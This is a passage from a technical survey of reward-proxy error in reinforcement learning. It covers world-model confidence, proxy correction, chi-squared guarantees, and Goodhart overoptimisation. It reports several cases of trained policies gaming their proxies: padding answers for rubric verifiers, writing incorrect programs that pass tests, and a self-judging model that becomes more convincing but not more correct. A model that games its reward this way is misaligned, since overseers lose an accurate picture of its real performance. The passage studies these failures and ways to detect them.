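Here z is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, T is the length of the attempt, t is the current step, γ is a discount factor, and H stops the target from falling too far in long attempts. If γ is 0.9 and H is large, the last step of a successful attempt has a target of 1, and the step five steps before it has a target of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. Every step of a failed attempt has a target of 0, even if the robot did most of the task correctly.

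MERL then measures the error. It replays the recorded actions inside the updated world model and compares the predicted frames with the recorded ones. It also compares the reward head's scores with their targets. A weighted sum of the two errors, smoothed over stages, gives a single figure ε, which MERL converts into a confidence between 0 and 1:

confidence = 1/(1 + (ε/ε₀)^κ)

The constant ε₀ is the error at which confidence is one half, and κ controls how sharply confidence falls as the error rises. Confidence then sets the weight of imagined experience in the update, from 5% to 95%, and the length of each imagined sequence, from 8 to 32 steps. When the error equals ε₀, imagined experience gets a weight of 50% and sequences last 20 steps. If the error doubles and κ is 2, confidence falls to 0.2, which lowers the weight to 23% and the length to 12 steps.

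Both the length of imagined sequences and their share of the policy's training experience need limits. Predictions can drift far from reality over long sequences, so even a small share of them can make the policy worse. Short sequences can also do this if they make up nearly all of its experience.

Some imagined sequences are also more accurate than others. MERL cannot check them directly, because the policy chose new actions whose outcomes were never recorded. It therefore uses the recorded attempts to train another model that predicts the error of each eight-step segment, and gives more influence to segments with low predicted error. On held-out segments, the correlation between predicted and actual error was 0.72 for the second segment of a sequence and 0.64 for the third and fourth.

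The main experiment used LIBERO-PRO, a set of simulated tasks with altered layouts and objects, so the "real" executions again came from a conventional simulator. The policy succeeded 30.2% of the time before reinforcement learning.

| Experience used for training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Real executions only | 77.2% |
| Real and imagined, fixed world model, no limits | 73.3% |
| Real and imagined, fixed world model, with limits | 75.1% |
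| Real and imagined, updated world model, no limits | 76.2% |
| Real and imagined, updated world model, with limits | 79.7% |

Imagined experience made the policy worse than learning from real executions alone unless MERL both updated the world model and limited its use. Updating alone recovered most of the loss but still left the policy slightly behind. The full method beat real executions alone by 2.5 points. It also reached a set of high success rates in 11% fewer stages, although this does not count the extra computation for the world model.

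A smaller test on a physical robot used 50 demonstrations for each of two tasks and no further robot time for training. The policy from the full method succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 24 of 40 for the version with an updated world model and no limits. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

MERL probably underestimates its world model's error, because the formulas for training the model and for measuring its error both average over the same batch of executions. If the model had memorised its latest six executions, MERL would rely on it more than its accuracy justified. Tests on held-out executions do show that updating made the models more accurate (the reward head's average error fell from 0.183 to 0.126), but MERL did not use those tests to set the limits during training.

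### Dividing a budget between dynamics and rewards

A developer who can improve both the reward model and the world model has to decide how much to spend on each. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between dynamics samples, which record the state that follows an action, and reward samples, which record how good the action was.

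They first separate the errors that the two models cause. If J is a policy's true return and Ĵ is its return in the learned models, then

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew/(1 − γ) + Mε_dyn/(1 − γ), where M = γL_r(1 + L_π)/(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))

Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest single-step errors of the reward model and the world model. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much the next state, the reward and the policy's action can change when their inputs change slightly.

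The first term is the reward error, repeated at every step and discounted. The second term accounts for compounding, since a wrong state leads to further errors. The policy responds to the wrong state with a different action and moves further from the true path. M measures how much this compounding magnifies the original error. The formula holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, so discounting must shrink later errors faster than compounding enlarges them.

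Timor and colleagues then assume that both errors fall as power laws: ε_dyn is proportional to N_dyn^(−α) and ε_rew to N_rew^(−β), where N is the number of samples. If the samples cost c_dyn and c_rew each, the division that minimises the bound satisfies

N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) × M × (c_rew/c_dyn) × (ε_dyn/ε_rew)

The errors on the right depend on the numbers of samples on the left, so a developer has to solve for both at once. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler rule, that spending on each model should be proportional to its term in the bound multiplied by its exponent. More money should go to a model if it causes more of the error and more data would reduce that error quickly.

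Suppose γ = 0.8, L_f = 0.5, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.25. Then γL_f(1 + L_π) = 0.5 and M = 0.8 × 1.25/0.5 = 2, so the bound is 5ε_rew + 10ε_dyn. Suppose also that each error equals one divided by the square root of its number of samples. The budget is 8,000 units, of which each dynamics sample uses 1 and each reward sample uses 4.

With equal exponents, the formula becomes N_dyn/N_rew = 2 × 4 × √(N_rew/N_dyn). If x is N_dyn/N_rew, then x^1.5 = 8 and x = 4. The developer should therefore buy 4,000 dynamics samples and 1,000 reward samples, spending 4,000 on each kind. The dynamics error is then 0.016 and the reward error is 0.032. Each term contributes 0.158 to the bound, for a total of 0.316. Buying 1,600 samples of each kind would cost the same but give a bound of 0.375.

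If a reward sample costs 32 instead, x^1.5 = 64 and x = 16. The budget now buys about 2,670 dynamics samples and 167 reward samples. The number of reward samples falls by five sixths, but their share of the budget rises from one half to two thirds because the reward model is now the larger source of error. When reference evaluations are expensive, it therefore makes sense to buy fewer of them, but not necessarily to spend less on them in total.

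The two models may also learn at very different rates. In an experiment with small neural networks, Timor and colleagues found exponents of 0.11 for the dynamics and 0.96 for the reward, so ten times as much data reduced the dynamics error by only 22% and the reward error by 89%. They measured average squared errors, whereas the theorem uses the largest error. With exponents like these, the best division changes with the budget. Money is better spent on reward samples at first because they reduce the error so quickly, but once the reward error is small, nearly all further money should go to the dynamics.

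The formula gives poor numerical estimates because the bound allows for the worst case at every step. The bound held in all 525 test cases but was typically about 65 times the actual error. In a separate set of 30 cases, the formula typically gave a ratio of dynamics to reward samples about 2,000 times too high. Replacing the worst-case constants with the measured effect of each error on the policy's value made the formula accurate to within about 5% in typical nonlinear cases. Measuring those effects requires evaluating the policy under slightly altered models, which may be impractical for large systems.

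Timor and colleagues also compare cheap, noisy reward labels with expensive, precise ones. For REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, independent label errors that average zero leave the gradient correct on average, and the variance they add falls as the number of trajectories grows. Suppose the average of four annotators' scores costs four times as much as one score and has a quarter of the variance. According to their bound, label errors then add the same variance whether the budget buys 100 trajectories scored by four annotators each or 400 scored by one each. Using 400 trajectories also reduces the other random variation in the gradient, so it is the better choice if generating them adds little expense. But more trajectories do not remove a systematic error that changes the gradient, such as a reward for padding.

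### Getting more from a few human labels

Human preferences are among the most expensive labels, so some methods try to use a few of them to correct many of a language model's judgements. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) starts with pairs of answers for which a language model has already chosen the better one. It estimates the probability that a person would agree with each choice, and reverses the choices that look wrong.

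AURA starts from a small set of comparisons that people have checked. For each comparison, it computes the difference between an existing reward model's internal features for the two answers, and it trains a network on these differences to predict agreement. It adjusts each prediction using similar comparisons and passes evidence from trusted cases to uncertain ones nearby. It then asks people to check the comparisons that are still uncertain or that would affect many others, adds their judgments and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

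On 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.9% of the time. AURA raised agreement to 67.2% with about 101 human labels, while four standard methods with 590 labels each lowered it to between 59.5% and 63.2%. If the 67.2% includes the labelled comparisons, and GPT-5.4 was wrong about them at its usual rate, then replacing its wrong judgments with the human labels would account for about 1.2 points of AURA's 3.3-point gain.

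The improvement was much larger for a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With about 279 labels, its agreement on 8,884 coding comparisons rose from 53.7%, barely better than chance, to 77.7%. But the result varied by almost ten points between runs.

Choosing which comparisons to label helped less than AURA's description might suggest. In a test with a third judge, agreement rose by 3.3 points when AURA chose the comparisons and by 2.8 points when it picked them at random. Passing evidence between similar comparisons mattered far more. Without that step, the method reversed more than 2,000 choices and agreement fell by about ten points. Using such a method without checking it on fresh labels could easily make the judge worse.

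AURA corrects a fixed set of preference judgements, and Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected set. To use AURA for reinforcement learning, a developer would have to train a reward model on the corrected judgements and then audit that model too.

Cheap proxy judgements can reduce the number of expert judgements a model needs, but not always. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu et al., ICML 2025) gives a set of conditions under which they provably do. The central condition is that the proxy responds differently to two prompts exactly when the expert would. The relationship between the proxy's responses and the expert's must also be smooth and simple enough to learn from a few examples. A model can then learn from proxy data which prompts call for the same response, and need expert data only to learn what that response should be.

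For example, suppose a trainee doctor always recommends twice the right dose but adjusts it correctly for each patient's age and kidney function. A few corrections from a specialist are enough to show that the dose should be halved. If the trainee instead ignores kidney function, patients who need different doses get the same recommendation, and adjusting the recommended dose alone can't give each of them the right one.

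If a verifier gives full marks to both padded and concise explanations, a formula that uses only the proxy score cannot correct it, because both explanations will still receive the same score. The correction needs other information, such as the number of irrelevant features. If an audit finds candidates with equal proxy scores but very different reference scores, rescaling the proxy will not be enough.

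These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so proxy data may still help when they fail. They are also hard to confirm with a small audit. A single pair of prompts can show that the proxy misses a distinction, but the proxy could agree with the expensive evaluation on many pairs and still miss a distinction elsewhere.

### Testing a corrected proxy on new cases

A case used to correct a proxy can no longer provide a fair test of it. As an extreme example, a developer could replace the proxy's score for each audited candidate with that candidate's reference score. This would reduce the selection error on those candidates to zero without improving the proxy on any others. Most corrections are less crude, but any correction fitted to 50 cases will partly fit chance features of those cases.

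Choosing between corrections creates the same problem, even if none of them was fitted to the data. Suppose a proxy judges 70% of cases correctly, and a developer tries 20 changes that don't affect its true accuracy. On 50 cases, the measured accuracy of each version has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 82% on average, but only about 70% on new cases. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to versions of the proxy instead of candidates. Versions of one proxy usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

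A developer can test the correction on reference evaluations set aside until it is final. Similar cases must all go either in this test set or in the set used to fit the correction. If ten answers to one prompt are split between the two, the correction can learn something about that prompt and appear to work on new material. Kong and colleagues grouped their data by original recording, so all starting positions from one recording, and all movements from those positions, went into the same set. Their test positions shared no recordings with the training data for the reward model or the auditor.

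A veto model requires a further split of the data. A reward model is usually more accurate on the cases it was trained on, so a veto model that learned from its errors on those cases would see too few errors and assign too little risk to new cases. Kong and colleagues therefore trained their veto model on data that the reward model had not used, and kept separate sets for choosing the settings and testing the selection. They had enough data to do this, with 32,000 pairs and 1,600 further starting positions.

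Thirty evaluations are too few to split into four useful sets, but cross-validation partly solves this problem. The developer divides the 30 prompts into five groups of six, fits the correction to four groups, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served as the test. Every evaluation contributes to both fitting and testing, but never in the same round. The result estimates how well this method of correcting the proxy works, but it becomes too optimistic if the developer uses it to choose among many corrections.

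Comparing the old and new proxies on the same fresh cases also helps. Suppose the old proxy is correct on 26 of 40 cases and the new one on 33. The 95% intervals for the two accuracies are 50% to 78% and 68% to 91%, which overlap. But if the new proxy fixed eight cases and broke one, the evidence of improvement is stronger than the overlap suggests. If the proxies were equally accurate, nine changed cases would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time.

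Once a developer changes the proxy in response to a test, the corrected version needs new test cases, because the old ones guided the correction. A developer who can run 90 evaluations could divide them into three batches of 30. The first batch audits the original proxy and guides the correction. The second tests the corrected version and, if that version fails, guides another correction, which the third batch tests.

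The same order would remove the weakness in MERL's error measurement. At each stage, MERL could measure the current world model's error on its six new executions before using them to update the model, without additional executions. Because the error would be measured before the update, it would usually be slightly too high for the updated model. Overestimating the error is safer than underestimating it, since the measured error limits the use of imagined data. RAVEL avoids the problem by holding its real episodes out of training.

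Old audit cases are still useful as regression tests, which check that a later change has not brought back a known fault. They cannot be used to estimate the proxy's error rate, because the developer has already corrected the proxy for those cases.

Part of the new batch of cases should consist of the corrected proxy's top-scoring candidates. A correction changes which candidates score highest, and some that the old proxy ranked low may now be at the top. An audit that concentrated on the candidates the old proxy scored highest will have checked few of these.

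## How optimisation breaks an agreement that held before training

An audit before training covers outputs from the starting policy or the auditor, but training changes what the policy produces. If one output in 10,000 has a fault that the proxy scores highly, a random audit of 50 outputs will almost certainly miss it. A run with two million rewards would include about 200 such outputs even if the fault stayed that rare, and training tends to make it more common. Padding became more common in this way under the sufficiency verifier. Ariq and Ahmad trained policies inside a frozen world model, and those policies lost real return even though the model had ranked existing policies well.

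An agreement figure measured before training can be accurate for the starting policy and wrong for the trained one. How much of the agreement remains depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point.

### A guarantee that shrinks as the policy moves

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove a lower limit on the true reward a policy gains when its proxy reward rises. The limit depends on the correlation r between the two rewards, measured on the starting policy's behaviour, and on how much that behaviour changes.

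The proof begins by standardising both rewards, which means subtracting the starting policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

Z̃ = rZ + U

The term rZ follows the true reward, and U is everything else that affects the proxy. Under the starting policy, U has mean zero and variance 1 − r², and is uncorrelated with Z.

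Let G be the trained policy's average Z, which is its true gain in standard deviations, and let G̃ be its average Z̃, the proxy gain. If Ū is its average U, then G̃ = rG + Ū, so

G = (G̃ − Ū)/r

Before training, Ū was zero. Training favours outputs with a high proxy reward Z̃. A high U raises Z̃ just as a high true reward does, so some of the gain in Z̃ may come from U.

To limit Ū, let p(x) be the share of the starting policy's behaviour that consists of x, and q(x) the trained policy's share. Because U averages zero under p,

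Ū = Σ U(x)[q(x) − p(x)] = Σ [U(x)√p(x)] × [(q(x) − p(x))/√p(x)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. The squares of the first factor sum to the variance of U, which is 1 − r². The squares of the second sum to Σ(q − p)²/p, a measure of change called the chi-squared divergence, or χ². Therefore Ū ≤ √((1 − r²)χ²), and

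G ≥ [G̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]/r

Suppose the correlation r is 0.9, so 1 − r² is 0.19, and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. At a divergence of 1, the guaranteed gain in true reward is (1 − √0.19)/0.9, or about 0.63 standard deviations. The guaranteed gain falls to 0.14 at a divergence of 4 and to zero at 1/0.19, or about 5.3. At larger divergences, the true reward may have fallen.

The best available guarantee in this example is 0.63. The same inequality applied to Z̃ limits the proxy gain to √χ², so a gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² divergence of at least 1.

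Dividing by r makes it look as if a less accurate proxy could give a larger guarantee, but it can't, because √χ² is never smaller than the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.5, the same gain and divergence guarantee only 0.27. (A sentence in Laidlaw and colleagues' main text has this the wrong way round, but their lemma is consistent with the calculation here.)

A small audit also leaves r uncertain. If 50 candidates give a correlation of 0.90, the usual 95% interval is about 0.83 to 0.94. The corresponding range for the divergence at which the guarantee disappears is about 3 to 9.

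### Why the divergence is hard to keep small

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) squares each change in probability and divides by the starting probability, so outputs that used to be rare dominate it. If training raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, that change alone adds about 100 to χ². The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far a language model has moved, averages the logarithm of the probability ratio and is only 0.08 in this example. If the starting policy could never produce the output, χ² is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

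Long outputs make the problem worse because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent choices. A χ² divergence of 0.02 per word grows to 1.02¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 6.2, over 100 words, which is already too much for the example above.

The guarantee disappears quickly under best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The table gives gains in standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed proxy scores. The last column shows the true gain if the two rewards are jointly normal.

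| Answers per prompt | Proxy gain | KL divergence | χ² divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 3.27 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 2.50 | 15.3 | 0.41 | 1.86 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 31.3 | None | 2.11 |

The guaranteed gain peaks at around eight answers and disappears by 64, while in the normal case the true gain keeps growing. Both columns are consistent with the same correlation. Which column is closer to the truth depends on how the proxy behaves on the starting policy's rarest high-scoring outputs, and a small random audit contains almost none of them.

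Laidlaw and colleagues also used the bound to design a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy reward. The penalty applies to the policy's occupancy (the states and actions it encounters), whereas developers of language models more often penalise KL divergence between action choices. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly smaller insulin doses at each step were close to the starting policy's choices but led to very different glucose levels. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising occupancy is equivalent to penalising action choices, so only the choice between χ² and KL matters.

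They tested both penalties on five tasks. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, but training without a penalty reduced the true reward below its starting level. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and the trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which let motorway traffic flow freely. The table gives median true rewards over five runs.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
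|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The χ² penalty did best on every task, although its lead on chatbot answers is within the variation between runs. Each result uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward on that task, so a developer would need reference evaluations to find it. Training also requires an extra network to estimate χ², and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate. On the pandemic task, even the best penalty recovered little of what training on the true reward achieved.

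### From Goodhart's law to a budget for optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure its effect on language models in detail. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies.

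The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

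In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fitted proxies of all sizes, and only β differed. This implies that good and bad proxies improved the policy at similar rates early on and differed mainly in how soon the improvement stopped. An audit of the starting policy's outputs could easily miss this difference.

For the true reward to fall, the proxy's errors must become larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring outputs. Independent, normally distributed noise makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain, as in the optimizer's curse, but does not turn it into a loss.

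Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explained geometrically how optimisation can break the agreement between a proxy and the true reward, even when both reward functions are fixed and simple. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the explanation in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The possible occupancies form a many-sided shape, and the two rewards stop rising together once optimisation reaches a face on which they disagree. For example, suppose a policy can leave a program unfinished, write a correct one, or write an incorrect one that passes the tests. The true rewards for these outcomes are 0, 1 and 0.2, and the proxy rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1. At first, the policy replaces unfinished programs with equal numbers of the other two, and both rewards rise, the true one to 0.6 and the proxy to 0.95. Once no unfinished programs remain, the policy can raise the proxy further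 only by replacing correct programs with incorrect ones that pass the tests, which brings the proxy to 1 but lowers the true reward to 0.2.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Leaving out the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the decline. The exact formula may not mean much, since a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

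Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data used to train the proxy, which Gao and colleagues had varied without finding a clear rule. In their model, rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the developer has M comparisons, and a share p of all possible responses is relevant to any one prompt. With a KL divergence of at most K, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

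If p is 1% and the developer has 10,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 5.3. Moving the policy further than a KL divergence of 5.3 adds nothing to the possible gain but still gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit to 7.6 and increase the maximum gain from about 3.3σ to 3.9σ. The general form of the rule was a good fit to experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people.

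A KL limit found with one method may not suit another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. The relation between proxy and gold scores differed much less between the two methods, so best-of-n sampling is a reasonable, though imperfect, preview of training.

### A verifier that fails and a rubric that leaves things out

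The rubric study by Mahmoud and colleagues follows the same process with language models as verifiers. Its four main runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier. Within each field, only the verifier differed. Each combination had one run, so the results don't show how much chance affects training.

On the starting policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of scientific ones, according to the majority of the three-model panel. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively. To see what training added, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share (weighted by importance) that all three panel members rejected.

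| Verifier and field | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The weaker verifier agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria before training. By the end of the medical run that used it, however, nearly two thirds of the newly credited improvement was spurious. The same pattern appeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

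The panel's score in that run rose from 0.246 to 0.379 and then fell to 0.360, so training still helped overall. Scores on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, followed a similar pattern. With the weaker verifier, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the stronger verifier, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The kinds of error hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. The verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement in 36% of cases, credited something the answer only implied in 35%, and accepted a related but different claim in 29%. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. An early audit might therefore have identified the faults that training later exploited, though it could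 not have measured how common they would become.

A better verifier cannot fix a rubric that leaves out something important. To separate verifier errors from omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. For the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when it did not.

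Training raised the completeness of the policy's answers by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content, so adding content usually raised the reward. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it by changing the weights.

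The stronger verifier reduced the harm. One panel member, GPT-5.4, was the only judge in a comparison of all four runs without the rubric. In that comparison, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after medical training with the weaker verifier and by 0.95 points with the stronger one. After science training, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### The hidden-anchor audit

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studied a model that judges its own answers. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school mathematics questions, judged them without seeing the correct answers, and learned by DPO to prefer those it had accepted. It then repeated this with new answers. Zhou compared the final answers with the known solutions, a check called the hidden anchor because neither the judge nor the training had access to it.

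After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The judge accepted 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%. Its selection error on pairs of one right and one wrong answer rose from about 0.34 to 0.47, close to guessing. When Zhou rewarded correctness instead and kept the rest of the training the same, the pass rate did not become inflated.

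An ordinary audit would have flagged the judge, since it was already passing 72% of answers when only 21% were correct. Zhou had also deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was 0.836 before training and the gap after training was only 0.086.

Zhou also proposes a risk score that a developer can calculate before training by multiplying the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share of answers that are wrong. According to Zhou, the score ranks settings by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking. This can be tested on four sizes of Qwen3, using averages over three runs and 128 audit questions.

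| Model size | Accuracy before | Wrong answers accepted before | Risk score | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.55 | 0.635 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.609 |
| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 0.620 |
| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.35 | 0.531 |

The risk score puts two of the six pairs of judges in the wrong order, because the 8-billion-parameter judge had the lowest score but the second-largest gap. The gaps are close together, so chance may explain part of this, but the score also relies on an error rate that changes during training. The 8-billion-parameter judge was the strictest at the start, yet after training it accepted 93% of the policy's wrong answers, more than the 4- and 14-billion-parameter judges did.

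The score is better at distinguishing low-accuracy settings from high-accuracy ones, partly because the gap mathematically can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

In another of Zhou's results, five runs with Gemma-3-12B started from the same model, which had a pass rate of about 0.65 and an accuracy of 0.24. In three runs, the pass rate rose to between 0.81 and 0.86 with no significant change in accuracy. In the other two, the pass rate stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64. Even a perfect audit of the starting policy could not have predicted this difference, because all five runs shared that policy.

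The new errors also fooled judges not used in training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of the Qwen model's wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced the share of wrong answers accepted on 128 questions to 1.2%, from 72% with a prompt that only asked the judge to recalculate. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. When used as the training reward, this version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Both methods require a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, writing down an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse.

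### Auditing for the policy that training will produce

Before any training, a developer can preview some of its effect by auditing outputs that the proxy has selected from a large pool. Zhou did this for 120 programming problems, with 16 programs for each. For a program picked at random, the proxy judge's pass rate exceeded the true pass rate by 0.20. For the program the judge scored highest of the 16, the gap was 0.588, while the true pass rate rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

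In a small audit, a developer could run the reference evaluation on the output with the highest proxy score and on one random output for each prompt. With 30 prompts, this takes 60 evaluations. If the top-scoring outputs have much higher proxy scores than the random ones but no higher reference scores, optimising the proxy is unlikely to help. Because the proxy is cheap, the developer can also sample many more outputs per prompt and compare the top-scoring output of 16 with the top-scoring output of 256 to see whether the reference score is still rising. Even then, the test can't reliably find outputs that the starting policy almost never produces. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 outputs has only about a 17% chance of appearing anywhere in Zhou's pool of 1,920 programs.

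This is one reason to limit how far the policy moves, but the right limit can be hard to set. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(proxy score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of one in 10,000 and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. Its probability rises to about 1.5% with λ = 0.2 and to 69% with λ = 0.1. Stopping training early is a simpler way to set a limit. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early in their experiments, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

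Knowing when to stop training requires reference evaluations of the current policy's outputs, and small samples reveal only large changes. In the medical run with the weaker verifier, the panel's score fell by 0.019 from its peak. If the change varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average change is 0.037 for an audit of 30 prompts and 0.012 for one of 300. The smaller audit would not reveal the fall. It is more likely to reveal a proxy score that keeps rising while the reference score stays flat, because that gap can become much larger.

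Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when the policy did not see the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unprompted. In all four runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, whereas the weaker verifier's score was still rising near the end. Because the signal depends on the rubric, it cannot detect what the rubric leaves out.

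Repeating the audit during training also renews the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved, since any policy can serve as its starting point. If the correlation is still 0.9 on the current policy's outputs, the divergence is measured from that policy and restarts at zero. If the correlation has dropped to 0.5, a further proxy gain of one standard deviation no longer guarantees any gain in true reward once the divergence reaches 1.3, and the developer should correct the proxy before continuing training.

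## Agreement figures that mislead because of the reference or the average

Training can change a policy so much that an agreement figure no longer applies to it, but the figure can also mislead about the candidates in the audit itself. Random mistakes in the reference make a good proxy look worse than it is. Mistakes that the proxy and the reference share make a bad proxy look better than it is. An average can hide a group of candidates that the proxy ranks in the wrong order.

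### When the reference makes random mistakes

Suppose the proxy orders a pair of candidates correctly with probability a, the reference does so with probability b, and their errors are independent. A pair has only two possible orders, so the two evaluations agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

observed accuracy = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If the proxy is right on 90% of pairs and the reference on 85%, this gives 0.765 + 0.015 = 0.78. The proxy therefore appears to be right on only 78% of pairs. Rearranging the formula shows that noise pulls the result towards one half:

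observed accuracy − ½ = (2b − 1)(a − ½)

The proxy's true accuracy is 90%, or 40 points above one half. Its measured agreement with this reference is only 78%, because errors in the reference reduce those 40 points to 70% of their size, or 28 points. If the reference guessed at random, agreement would be about 50% however accurate the proxy was.

Independent noise in the reference labels makes two proxies harder to tell apart, although it does not change which one is expected to look better. For example, true accuracies of 90% and 80% can appear as 78% and 71% agreement. Detecting the difference then takes about three times as many pairs if each proxy has its own sample. A developer who requires 85% agreement would also wrongly reject the proxy that is 90% accurate.

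Noise in the reference evaluations also lowers correlations. Suppose the true success rates of a set of robot policies have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each policy gets 20 real trials. For success rates near 50%, chance gives each measured rate a standard error of 11 points. A world model that predicted every true rate perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.80 with the measured rates. With 80 trials per policy, the correlation would be about 0.94.

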